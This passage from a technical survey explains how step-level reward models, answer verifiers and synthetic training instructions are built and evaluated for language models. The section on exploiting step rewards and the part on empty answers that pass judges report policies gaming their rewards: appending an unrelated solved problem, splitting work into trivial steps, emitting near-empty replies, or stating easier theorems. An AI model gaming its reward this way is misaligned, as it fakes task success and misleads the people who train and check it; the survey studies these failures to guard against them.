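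The labels from that project became PRM800K, which *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) calls the most widely used dataset of its kind. Its 800,000 labels cover only 12,000 problems, or about 67 per problem, so extending it to new subjects would be expensive. Annotators could mark a step as positive, negative or neutral, but training treats neutral steps as either positive or negative.

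ProcessBench, a common test for step judges, contains 3,400 solutions that 12 models wrote to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one, and a judge has to find that step or conclude that there is no error. The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. A judge with 45% accuracy on flawed solutions and 90% on sound ones scores 60, while a judge that approves everything scores 0.

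### Finishing the solution many times

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the annotators with sampling. A model continues the solution several times from the end of a given step, and a program compares each final answer with the reference answer. The step's estimated value is

Q = continuations that reach the right answer / continuations sampled

If six of eight continuations succeed after step two but only one of eight succeeds after step three, the value falls from 0.75 to 0.125, so step three probably contains a mistake. The usual labelling rule would still label step three correct, because it requires only one continuation to succeed. That continuation may have corrected the mistake by redoing the calculation, or it may have contained a second mistake that cancelled the first.

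If a step is labeled correct whenever at least one sampled continuation reaches the right answer, sampling more continuations makes a flawed step more likely to pass. When continuations from a flawed step succeed one time in eight, the step has a 66% chance of passing with eight continuations and an 88% chance with sixteen. A sound step in a hard problem can also be labeled incorrect, because the model may be unable to finish the problem from there.

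Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, compared three judges built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose ProcessBench scores show how much the labels matter:

| Source of the step labels | GSM8K (easiest) | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH (hardest) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
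| Final result, copied to every step (FreePRM) | 74.2 | 58.8 | 39.0 | 40.1 | 53.0 |

Continuation labels did almost as well as human labels on grade-school problems but very badly on olympiad problems. The human labels cover a different set of solutions, which may explain part of the gap.

The result in the last row is surprising because FreePRM's labels are so crude. If the final answer is wrong, it labels every step wrong, including the sound ones. To compensate, it lets the judge put some of its probability on a third option, "unsure", which training sometimes accepts at random in place of the labelled verdict. The last step has no such option and carries extra weight, because its label is the most reliable. In an experiment on a fifth of the data, the average was 49.1 with both the random acceptance and the extra weight, and 28.5 without them.

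All the automatic labels in the table still depend on a reference answer from outside the model. They save people from marking steps by hand, but they can't be made for a problem whose answer nobody knows.

### Judges that explain their verdict

Most PRMs are classifiers, which output a score for each step without giving a reason. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that reads the problem, the solution so far and the new step, then writes an analysis before giving a verdict of "positive" or "negative". Training with GRPO rewards the judge when its verdict matches a label derived from checking 16 continuations against the reference answer, which remains the external signal.

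Xiong and colleagues also changed how they turned continuations into labels. One of their rules divides the value after a step by the value before it and rejects the step if the ratio is 0.7 or less. In the example above, the ratio for step three is 0.125 / 0.75 = 0.17, so the step fails. Another rule adds a term for progress:

Q(after) + 0.8 · [P(after) − P(before)]

P is the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, which equals 1 − (1 − Q)⁴. Step three lowers P from 99.6% to 41.4%. The sum is 0.125 − 0.8 · 0.582 = −0.34, so the step fails because the sum isn't above zero.

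A judge with 7 billion parameters scored 53.8 on ProcessBench when trained on labels from the usual rule, 60.5 with the ratio rule and 61.9 with the progress rule. A classifier trained on the progress rule's labels scored only 39.7. With the ratio rule, removing written reasoning from reinforcement learning lowered the score from 60.5 to 47.9. The training set also needed equal numbers of right and wrong steps, because without them the judge learnt to approve too many steps and scored 47.9.

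How a solution is divided into steps also matters. Splitting at blank lines often separates an equation from the sentence that introduces it, which leaves the judge with fragments. Xiong and colleagues instead taught the policy to divide its own solutions into self-contained parts. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this cut the average solution from 9.9 steps to 6.8 without lowering accuracy. It also reduced the number of steps that needed continuations.

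Using the judge to select training examples improved the policy modestly. For each problem, Xiong and colleagues picked the policy's correct solution with the highest average step score, then fine-tuned the policy on the selected solutions. Average accuracy on two maths tests rose from 60.1% to 63.0%, compared with 60.9% when they selected by final answer alone. The judge helped more when it checked each step as the policy solved problems. The policy discarded rejected steps and tried each again up to five times, which raised accuracy from 57.4% to about 63%.

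Labelling 40,000 problems by sampling continuations took about 14 days on eight A100 processors. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) instead measures how a step changes the model's own probabilities for the reference answer and for several wrong answers. If a step raises the right answer's probability from 10% to 40% and lowers a wrong answer's from 20% to 10%, its score is log(4) − log(0.5), or about 2.1. This method took 84% less time than sampling continuations and produced better judges. It was unreliable for the first steps, when the model could not yet predict the answer well, so the best version sampled continuations for those steps.

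### Many verdicts on the same step

Rahman and colleagues did not use the reference answer. They collected about 64,000 solutions to 8,000 problems and had Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times, judging every step. They labeled each step by majority vote. They then picked one of each solution's 16 checks that agreed with the vote on every step, and trained a judge with 14 billion parameters on the selected checks.

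On ProcessBench, this judge scored 67.5, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks. A judge trained on checks by a verifier that had seen the reference answer scored 66.4. The difference from 67.5 is small, but it could plausibly arise because a verifier that knows the answer tends to approve flawed steps in solutions that reach the right answer and reject sound steps in those that don't.

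The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. Single checks agreed with their labels on 76% of steps, and the vote of 16 checks agreed on 89%. The vote would have reached about 99% if the checks had made independent mistakes, so they must share many of their errors.

These step labels were made without human labels or reference answers. The outside information came from the verifier, a newer model more than twice the size of the judge. Much of the benefit remained when the verifier was another 14-billion-parameter model: the vote scored 65.1 and single checks scored 61.8.

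Rahman and colleagues then used the judges to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The reward in the main experiment was the judge's final verdict on the whole solution, which it gave after going through the steps. The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests:

| Source of the reward | ProcessBench score of the judge | Accuracy of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 34.5% |
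| Reference answers | – | 43.9% |
| Judge that gives only verdicts | 67.5 | 44.1% |
| Judge that explains each verdict | 65.7 | 47.4% |

The judge that was slightly worse at finding errors produced the better policy. Similarly, in Lee, Phatale and colleagues' summary experiment, the more accurate reward model produced the worse policy. The lead over reference answers is not very secure, because two of the six tests have only 30 problems each, and on both the lead is a single problem. Random rewards produced no improvement here, so the gains are unlikely to be the kind that *Spurious Rewards* found. Training on majority votes collapsed after 150 steps.

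### Reading a model's own probabilities

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, had no stronger model write out checks. They put a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and read off how probable a language model finds each sign. To score the possibility that the first error is in step j, they add up logarithms:

S(j) = log p₁⁺ + … + log pⱼ₋₁⁺ + log pⱼ⁻

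Here pₜ⁺ and pₜ⁻ are the model's probabilities for a plus and a minus after step t. Suppose the probabilities of a plus after steps one, two and three are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Multiplying the probabilities, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms, gives 0.10 for a first error in step one, 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.18 for step two and 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.7 = 0.50 for step three. The chance of no error is 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.22, so the best guess is that the first error is in step three.

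These guesses are poor when the model sees one solution at a time. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore put about 13 solutions into a single prompt, so that the signs on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. They then trained a PRM, built on the same Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct model, to choose error positions that make the whole batch probable. The PRM could do this by giving every solution the same label, because a consistent pattern is easy to predict. They therefore added a penalty for when more than about three-quarters of a batch has its first error in step one or no error at all.

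The training solutions came from PRM800K, without its labels or any reference answers, so the only external signal was whatever the base model had learnt earlier. The trained model averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, 11 points higher than when the same base model scored solutions one at a time. However, that baseline doesn't let the model reason. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, the same base model scored 52.2 without any PRM training when it could write out its judgement and vote over several attempts.

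The weaker scores mattered little for choosing among answers. Given eight answers per question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the unsupervised PRM chose a right answer 60.1% of the time on average, and nine supervised PRMs did so 60.0–60.8% of the time. A perfect chooser would have reached 69.1%. The test therefore hardly separates good PRMs from bad ones, and all of them missed many available right answers.

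### Rewarding only the verdict on the answer

A model judging whether an answer is right will often check the steps without being told to. In one example, a solution gave 1 as the value of 0 raised to an enormous power because it applied the rule that any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1. Qwen3-4B, without special training, detected that the solution had swapped the base and the exponent.

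*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TIPS, a training method built on this habit. The judge writes out its reasoning, a label for each step and a verdict on the final answer. Its reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if not, regardless of the step labels. But GRPO reinforces everything in a successful response, including the reasoning that led to the correct verdict.

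Fan and colleagues give a lower bound on how much the judge's reasoning must reveal about the steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and H is uncertainty, both in bits. Z is the written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome and R what the judge knows before it starts to reason. P_e is the judge's error rate, and H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty of an event with that probability. If two outcomes are equally likely before the judge reasons, the initial uncertainty is one bit. If the judge ends up wrong 10% of the time, H_b(P_e) is 0.47 bits. If the step labels leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must carry at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the step labels.

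This doesn't guarantee that the judge finds the wrong step, because reasoning that revealed only that some step was wrong could also satisfy the bound. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved somewhat like this in training. Its verdicts kept improving, while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell.

Other models did much better. With only 3,200 solutions, each labelled right or wrong as a whole, TIPS raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. Without training for the task, GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.3, although the older reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. The non-thinking version of Qwen3-4B rose from 63.8 to 77.7, but it gained just 0.7 points when it had to give labels without reasoning. Training it to solve maths problems instead of judging solutions slightly lowered its score, so the improvement didn't come from better problem-solving.

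The explanations were less reliable than the labels. Two annotators read the non-thinking judge's output on 60 solutions. The judge had identified the first error correctly in 47 cases, but explained it accurately in only 38 of those.

TIPS still needs checkable final answers, and it works less well where success depends only loosely on individual steps. On tool-use tasks, the thinking judge's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues did not train a policy with their judges, but they did use them to choose among eight answers. There, using a judge that scored 25 points higher on ProcessBench raised accuracy only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

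### How policies exploit step rewards

Dense rewards give a policy more to exploit. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, the policy sometimes added an unrelated problem and its correct solution to the end of a response. The judge graded that solution instead and gave it full marks, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. The researchers stopped this by rejecting any response with text after its final answer.

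Other exploits came from the formulas for combining step scores. When 40% of the reward was the share of steps that the judge approved, the policy broke simple operations into tiny steps. Adding sixteen trivial correct steps to a four-step solution with one mistake raises the share of correct steps from 75% to 95%. When a formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution into a single step. More generally, rewarding the reasoning text itself can make it a less faithful record of what the model does.

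The step verdicts were still useful when Rahman and colleagues applied them selectively. In solutions with above-average rewards, training reinforced only the approved steps, and in the rest it discouraged only the rejected ones. Average accuracy on three tests was 44.0%, compared with 41.1% when training used only the final verdict. This method also encouraged the model to write tiny steps unless the researchers added penalties.

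Gadetsky and colleagues report that their unsupervised PRM resisted reward hacking better than a supervised one. They trained both on the same PRM800K solutions with the same architecture, and only the supervised PRM saw the human labels. Each then provided the reward for training three policies, with three runs per setting. The table shows average accuracy on three maths tests, using the last saved version before any hacking:

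| Policy | Reference answers | Supervised PRM | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%; hacked after several hundred steps | 47.3%; not hacked |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | No usable policy; hacked within 50 steps | 54.3%; not hacked |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | No usable policy; hacked at about step 30 | 48.6%; hacked at about step 100 |

Policies that hacked the supervised PRM learnt to write almost nothing, such as a couple of line breaks, which received a reward of about 0.65. Qwen2.5-7B hacked the unsupervised PRM by writing one correct step and stopping. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it set up the two cases, then stopped, and received a reward of 0.99. In these experiments, a solution's reward was roughly its lowest step score, so further steps could lower the reward but not raise it. Gadetsky and colleagues call this hacking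 milder, and the text does make sense, but it leaves the maths problem unsolved.

To find the cause, the researchers trained another PRM by the ordinary supervised method on labels from the unsupervised PRM. Qwen2.5-7B hacked this PRM too, but by writing a full solution as one long step rather than giving an empty answer. The labels therefore seem to affect how the policy hacks a PRM more than the training method does. But the experiment used only Qwen2.5-7B, which had hacked both original PRMs, so it can't show why the other two policies never hacked the unsupervised one.

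Adding a reward from reference answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent hacking of the supervised PRM, which came even earlier for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The unsupervised PRM held up longer with all three policies, but they were all Qwen models and the comparison included only one supervised PRM. These results are too limited to show that PRMs trained without human labels are generally harder to exploit.

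## How can a model check a finished answer?

Most methods for training step judges still need a verdict on the final answer. An outcome verifier supplies it. The verifier may be a program, a model that compares the answer with a reference, or a model that sees only the question and the answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. The table starts with the checks that depend least on a model's opinion:

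| Check | Typical false positive (accepts a wrong answer) | Typical false negative (rejects a right answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A valid proof of a misstated theorem | A sound proof with a small gap |
| Program run | Code that fails only on untested inputs | A right result in an unexpected format |
| Model with a reference answer | An empty reply that looks like the start of a solution | A right answer that is less specific than the reference |
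| Model without a reference | A mistake the judge would make too | A right answer the judge couldn't have found |

False positives and false negatives matter most on hard problems. Suppose a policy writes 16 answers, all of them wrong, and the verifier accepts one. GRPO, which scales each reward relative to the others in the group, gives that answer a weight of about 3.9. If the verifier had accepted eight of the 16, each would have a weight of only 1. A single false positive can therefore dominate an update. When only one answer is right, a false negative can also remove the only correct example the policy could have learnt from.

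### Programs and proof checkers

A program can check code by running it on a set of tests, and a maths answer by extracting the final result and comparing it with the reference. Confident wording doesn't affect either check, but both are rigid. A strict comparison rejects 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. A sorting function that deletes repeated values passes every test in which no value repeats.

Programs can check some answers without a reference answer. LADDER, an example from He and colleagues, is a method for training models to solve integrals. Finding an integral can be difficult, but a program can test a proposed solution by evaluating it numerically at a few points.

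A proof checker such as Lean reads a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and results already established. It needs no reference proof to compare against, and usually takes seconds. It rejects a proof with a gap, even one that any mathematician could fill. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof with this kind of verdict as the reward, on millions of maths problems that software had translated into formal language.

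### Comparing an answer with a reference

When a right answer can take many forms, developers can give a judge the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and ask whether the two answers match. Someone still has to decide what counts as a match. For example, *Judging the Judges* (2024) tells its human graders to reject "December" when the reference is "December 20", but to accept "December 20, in Paris" if the extra detail is right.

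Judges that are given a reference answer tend to be strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which covers legal questions with official answers, a judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. It rejected an answer the raters had accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one they had rejected in 0.9%. Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. The judge would have been right to reject these under the "December" rule, so part of the disagreement is about how specific an answer must be rather than the judge's ability.

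A model can judge an answer much more accurately when it has a reference answer to compare it with. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a test in which a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) was 64.5% without help, 85.2% with background information and 91.9% with a reference answer. Part of the gain from the reference is mechanical, because a right answer often just repeats it. For summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, a reference seemed to make the judge flag more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was clear under only one of two scoring rules.

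Judges also don't always follow the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and told judges to grade by the reference they received. For a question about goalkeepers, they changed the reference from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. A judge following this instruction should accept "Joyce John II" and reject "Buffon". On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy in grading by the reference fell from 98.5% with correct references to 49.8% with false ones, no better than guessing. Most of the errors were rejections of answers that matched the false reference.

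The paper's results suggest that newer models have largely overcome this limitation, although the paper presents it as fundamental. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. On the science questions, the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B fell to 49.3%, while the version trained to reason at length fell only to 85.2%. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not solve the problem. For training, the weakness matters most when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date.

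### Empty answers that pass

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because of the judge's false positives. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared the policy's answers with reference answers. It kept accepting the policy's responses as they shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step."

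The researchers then submitted ten such responses, including punctuation marks and a blank space, to a range of judges. On a set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted the blank space as a correct answer 76.8% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" 67.0% of the time, GPT-4o 28.9%, o1 3.4% and Claude 4 0.5%. Even a model specially trained as a verifier accepted a blank space for 66.8% of competition maths problems.

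Having the judge reason first or taking a majority vote among several verdicts did not reliably help, but removing the question from the judge's prompt did. A judge that sees the question may start to solve it, find that its own solution matches the reference, and fail to check the answer it was meant to grade.

To repair the fault, Zhao and colleagues sampled 20,000 examples from a set of 160,000 used to train verifiers. They had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution to each, kept only its first sentence and labelled that sentence as a wrong answer. They then trained two models on the original set plus these examples. On the general questions, neither model accepted any of the ten empty responses more than 0.2% of the time. The smaller model also agreed closely with people's judgements of ordinary answers, so it had not just learnt to reject more. The repair was less complete on another set of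 open questions, where the larger model accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time.

### Judging without a reference

Without a reference answer, the judge has to work out whether an answer is right. *VerifyBench* (2025) prompts the judge to analyse the problem and the answer, then finish with "Yes" or "No".

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's ability to judge an answer depends on its ability to answer the question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers. Each took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, collected answers from six models, and had people mark all 1,200. Five of the models judged the answers with no reference answer, with one they had written themselves, or with one written by a person.

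The table shows how well three judges agreed with the human verdicts. It uses Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Could it answer the question itself? | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
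| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | No | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The model judges did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer themselves, unless they had a human reference answer. Writing their own answer first didn't help, because that answer was wrong. A good reference mattered more than a strong judge. The small model Qwen2.5-7B could judge better with human references than GPT-4o could without them.

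The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its answers worked nearly as well as human references, with an average kappa of 0.61 compared with 0.69. With subtly wrong references, average kappa fell to 0.21, below the 0.46 for no reference. Such errors are easy to miss. GPT-4 wrote all 40 of the existing benchmark's references, and 15 of them had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

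These judges are old, and a current model could answer many more of the questions, which would move those questions from the "No" rows of the table to the "Yes" rows. But that wouldn't show that a judge can assess answers to the questions it still can't answer, which are also the ones where a policy has the most to learn.

### When is checking easier than solving?

How much a model can learn from its own verdicts depends on what Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the generation-verification gap:

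gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that checks them, and J is average accuracy. In the simplest case, filtering keeps only the answers that g accepts. When a model checks its own answers, f and g are the same.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and it accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The accepted answers make up 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.44 of the total, and 0.32 / 0.44 = 73% of them are right. The gap between this and the original 40% is 33 percentage points. If the model accepted 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, the gap would be zero, however accurate its answers were. The relative gap is the gap divided by the distance from the original accuracy to 100%, here 33 / 60 = 55%.

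Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models of different sizes and had the models score them. On maths problems, the smallest models had almost no gap. With the most stable scoring methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. When one model checked another's answers, a stronger checker widened the gap and a stronger writer narrowed it, because a strong writer's mistakes are harder to spot.

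The gap also depended on the type of task. On trivia questions, it was below one percentage point for every Qwen2 model, including the largest, which answered 41% correctly. A model needs much the same knowledge to check the name of a person or a place as to produce it.

Even an easy check helps a model that checks its own work only if the model can perform it reliably. Small sudoku puzzles should be well suited to checking, since the rules are simple and finding a solution takes search. Filtering answers with its own checks raised the accuracy of the Qwen2 model with 72 billion parameters from 8.8% to 25.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 2.1% of the puzzles and gained nothing, because its checks were unreliable. A short program could have checked the puzzles for either model.

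In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) qualify the result on trivia. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. Every model learnt to recognise a fact as true before it could state the fact when asked. With more training, the difference between recognising and stating facts usually disappeared.

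Tests of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on real events gave similar results. The models could neither recall nor recognise many lottery numbers, which few sources repeat, but could do both for recent stock-market closing prices. Other facts fell in between, and the models could recognise them but not recall them. A gap can therefore exist for partly learnt facts even when the average gap over many questions is close to zero. The two studies also tested different things, since Song and colleagues had models check their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues mostly gave them statements to check.

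Their experiments also revealed a source of false positives. When they retrained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A judge without a reference may therefore accept outdated answers that it would no longer give.

### A model that checks its own arithmetic

He and colleagues had a model do its own checking on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 97 from 25, 4 and 3 as 25 × 4 − 3. One calculation is enough to check a combination that took trial and error to find.

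Researchers trained two small base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote a solution, then answered a second prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and its verdict became the reward. Around step 200, the share of correct rewards fell as the model began to exploit mistakes in its own checking. The share then recovered and settled above 50%, while the number of puzzles solved kept rising. Both models ended up more accurate than when they were trained with their own confidence as the reward.

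Instruction tuning made a large difference. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B started above 60% accuracy, already higher than the base version's final accuracy, and finished above 80%. It also learnt with either of two checking prompts, whereas the base version learnt with only one. A base model may be able to do the arithmetic needed to check a solution but still fail to follow the instruction to check it.

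He and colleagues class this reward as external because arithmetic settles whether a solution is right. But the model itself did the check, so no new information entered the training loop. The task, Countdown, is also very simple. A few lines of code could check the answers instead, and success here doesn't show that a model can check answers for which no such code exists.

### Checking proofs written in words

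Proofs in ordinary mathematical language are much harder to check, because they often have no final number to compare and no program can follow their reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to check such proofs, then used that model's scores to train a model to write them.

Mathematicians first scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier learnt to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. Its reward was

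R = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

This reward gives a verifier full credit for scoring a bad proof 0, even if the verifier invents the flaws it lists. DeepSeek therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's criticisms, and used those grades to train a second verifier, called a meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws exist and justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score with invented flaws receives no reward.

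The average grade of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But these grades came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

The model that writes proofs also had to assess its own work. Without special training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its new reward was

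R = 0.76 · (proof score) + 0.24 · (accuracy of self-score) · (quality of self-criticism)

with zero for a response in the wrong format. The verifier supplies the proof score and the grade for self-criticism. Suppose the proof deserves 0. A model that claims it is perfect receives nothing, while one that describes its flaws accurately receives 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1. The model therefore does best by finding its mistakes and fixing them before it answers.

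As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so DeepSeek automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof many times. DeepSeek then ran several checks on each analysis that reported a flaw and decided by vote whether to accept it. A proof received the lowest score given by any analysis, provided that enough analyses with that score were accepted. If no reported flaw was accepted, the proof received a 1. DeepSeek sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

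For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best. It kept checking and revising for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results are more convincing than the model's lead over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on DeepSeek's own problems, where the company's verifier did the grading.

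DeepSeek's verifier needed no reference proofs, but human experts had taught it and the meta-verifier what counts as a flaw. The results show that a model can apply what it learned from experts to harder proofs, at least in competition mathematics.

### What a formal checker leaves to people

A proof that passes 64 checks by the same model can still contain an error that the model always misses. A formal checker like Lean rules out such errors. By late 2026, Lean had accepted AI-written proofs of long-open problems. A person doesn't have to read these proofs to know that they are valid, but does have to read the formal statement of each theorem and the definitions behind it, because Lean doesn't check whether they express what the author meant.

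A translator who overlooks one of Lean's conventions can turn a false claim into a provable one. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0 in Lean, so that the result is still a natural number. Lean will therefore accept a proof that some natural number n satisfies n − 1 = n, since 0 − 1 = 0. Contradictory assumptions are just as dangerous, because anything can be proved from them.

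One model can translate the theorem and another can compare the translation with the original wording, but both are making judgments that can't be checked against a reference. An occasional mistranslation does limited harm in training, because a valid proof of a different theorem is still practice in proving theorems. The risk is greater if the policy writes both the statement and the proof, because it can then earn the reward by stating an easier theorem.

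## How do models write and filter training instructions?

A model that states its own theorems writes its own training problems, which contractors and customers did for InstructGPT. Flaws at this stage are hard to repair later. For example, if a question has no right answer, a verifier can't find one, but a majority vote will still select a wrong answer.

### Self-Instruct

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with an instruction and one example. They then used GPT-3, which had no training in following instructions, to extend the list by repeating four steps:

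1. GPT-3 receives eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two from its own earlier output, and continues the list with new ones.
2. It classifies each new instruction as a classification task (such as sorting reviews into positive and negative) or something else.
3. It writes an input and an answer. For classification tasks, it picks the answer first and then writes an input to match. In the usual order its data were lopsided. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote sentences without any.
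4. A filter removes instructions that closely resemble earlier ones, are too long or too short, or mention things such as images that the model can't process. The rest join the pool.

Self-Instruct used GPT-3 to generate 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the answer was correct in only 58%, and 54% of the examples had no fault in the instruction, input or answer.

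Training on this data still helped greatly. On 119 language tasks outside the training data, GPT-3's score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9, while an early version of InstructGPT scored 40.8. On 252 new instructions closer to everyday use, people found the newly trained model's answers acceptable almost as often as those of the early InstructGPT, with a gap of 5%. Before this training, GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and often failed to stop, so much of the gain probably came from learning what an answer looks like.

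The improvement nearly levelled off after 16,000 instructions. Replacing the answers to the same instructions with those of a newer InstructGPT improved the result by another 10%, so the quality of the answers limited the model more than the number of instructions did.

### Where later instructions came from

Alpaca, an open model from 2023, used the Self-Instruct method but took its data from text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). The same paper added a list of topics to Self-Instruct and had the model write adversarial instructions on them to get more variety.

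Evol-Instruct (2023) used a model to make existing instructions harder, for instance by adding a constraint or another step of reasoning. The model might rewrite "Write a poem about the sea" as "Write a sonnet about the sea that never names it".

Backtranslation works in the opposite direction, from answer to instruction. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had a model write the instruction that each of a set of web texts would answer. The model then selected the best pairs for its own training. On the Alpaca leaderboard, a LLaMA model trained this way for two rounds beat every other LLaMA-based model that had not learnt from a stronger model's answers. Because people wrote the answers, though for other purposes, the method brings in human text that Self-Instruct lacks.

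Magpie (2024) generates instructions with a chat model, without example tasks or texts. A chat model has learnt the format of a conversation, including the marker that opens the user's turn. If the input stops right after that marker, the model continues with a plausible user message, which it can then answer. The resulting instructions probably resemble the conversations in the model's training data.

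### What filters get wrong

All these methods produce more text than is worth training on, and each way of filtering it makes typical mistakes:

| Filter | Wrongly keeps | Wrongly discards |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to earlier instructions | The same task in other words | A new task in nearly the same words |
| Difficulty for the current model | A problem that looks hard because its reference answer is wrong | A hard problem that the model happened to fail every time |
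| A judge's verdict | A flaw the judge also misses | Sound items that the judge misreads |
| Agreement among answers | An ambiguous question that splits the answers | An easy but sound question |

Self-Instruct measures the similarity between instructions with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It discards an instruction that scores 0.7 or more against any earlier one. "Translate this sentence into Finnish" shares four of its five words with "Translate this sentence into French", so it scores 0.8 and is discarded. "Compose some verses on the ocean" shares only "the" with "Write a poem about the sea", so it scores 0.17 and is kept.

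Another filter selects problems by difficulty, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which trains a model on optimisation problems, has the model try each problem eight times and drops those it solves every time or not at all. Half the training problems then come from those it solved only once or twice. However, eight attempts are a small sample. If a model solves a problem one time in twenty, all eight attempts will fail 66% of the time, so the filter will usually remove a problem that the model could just about learn from.

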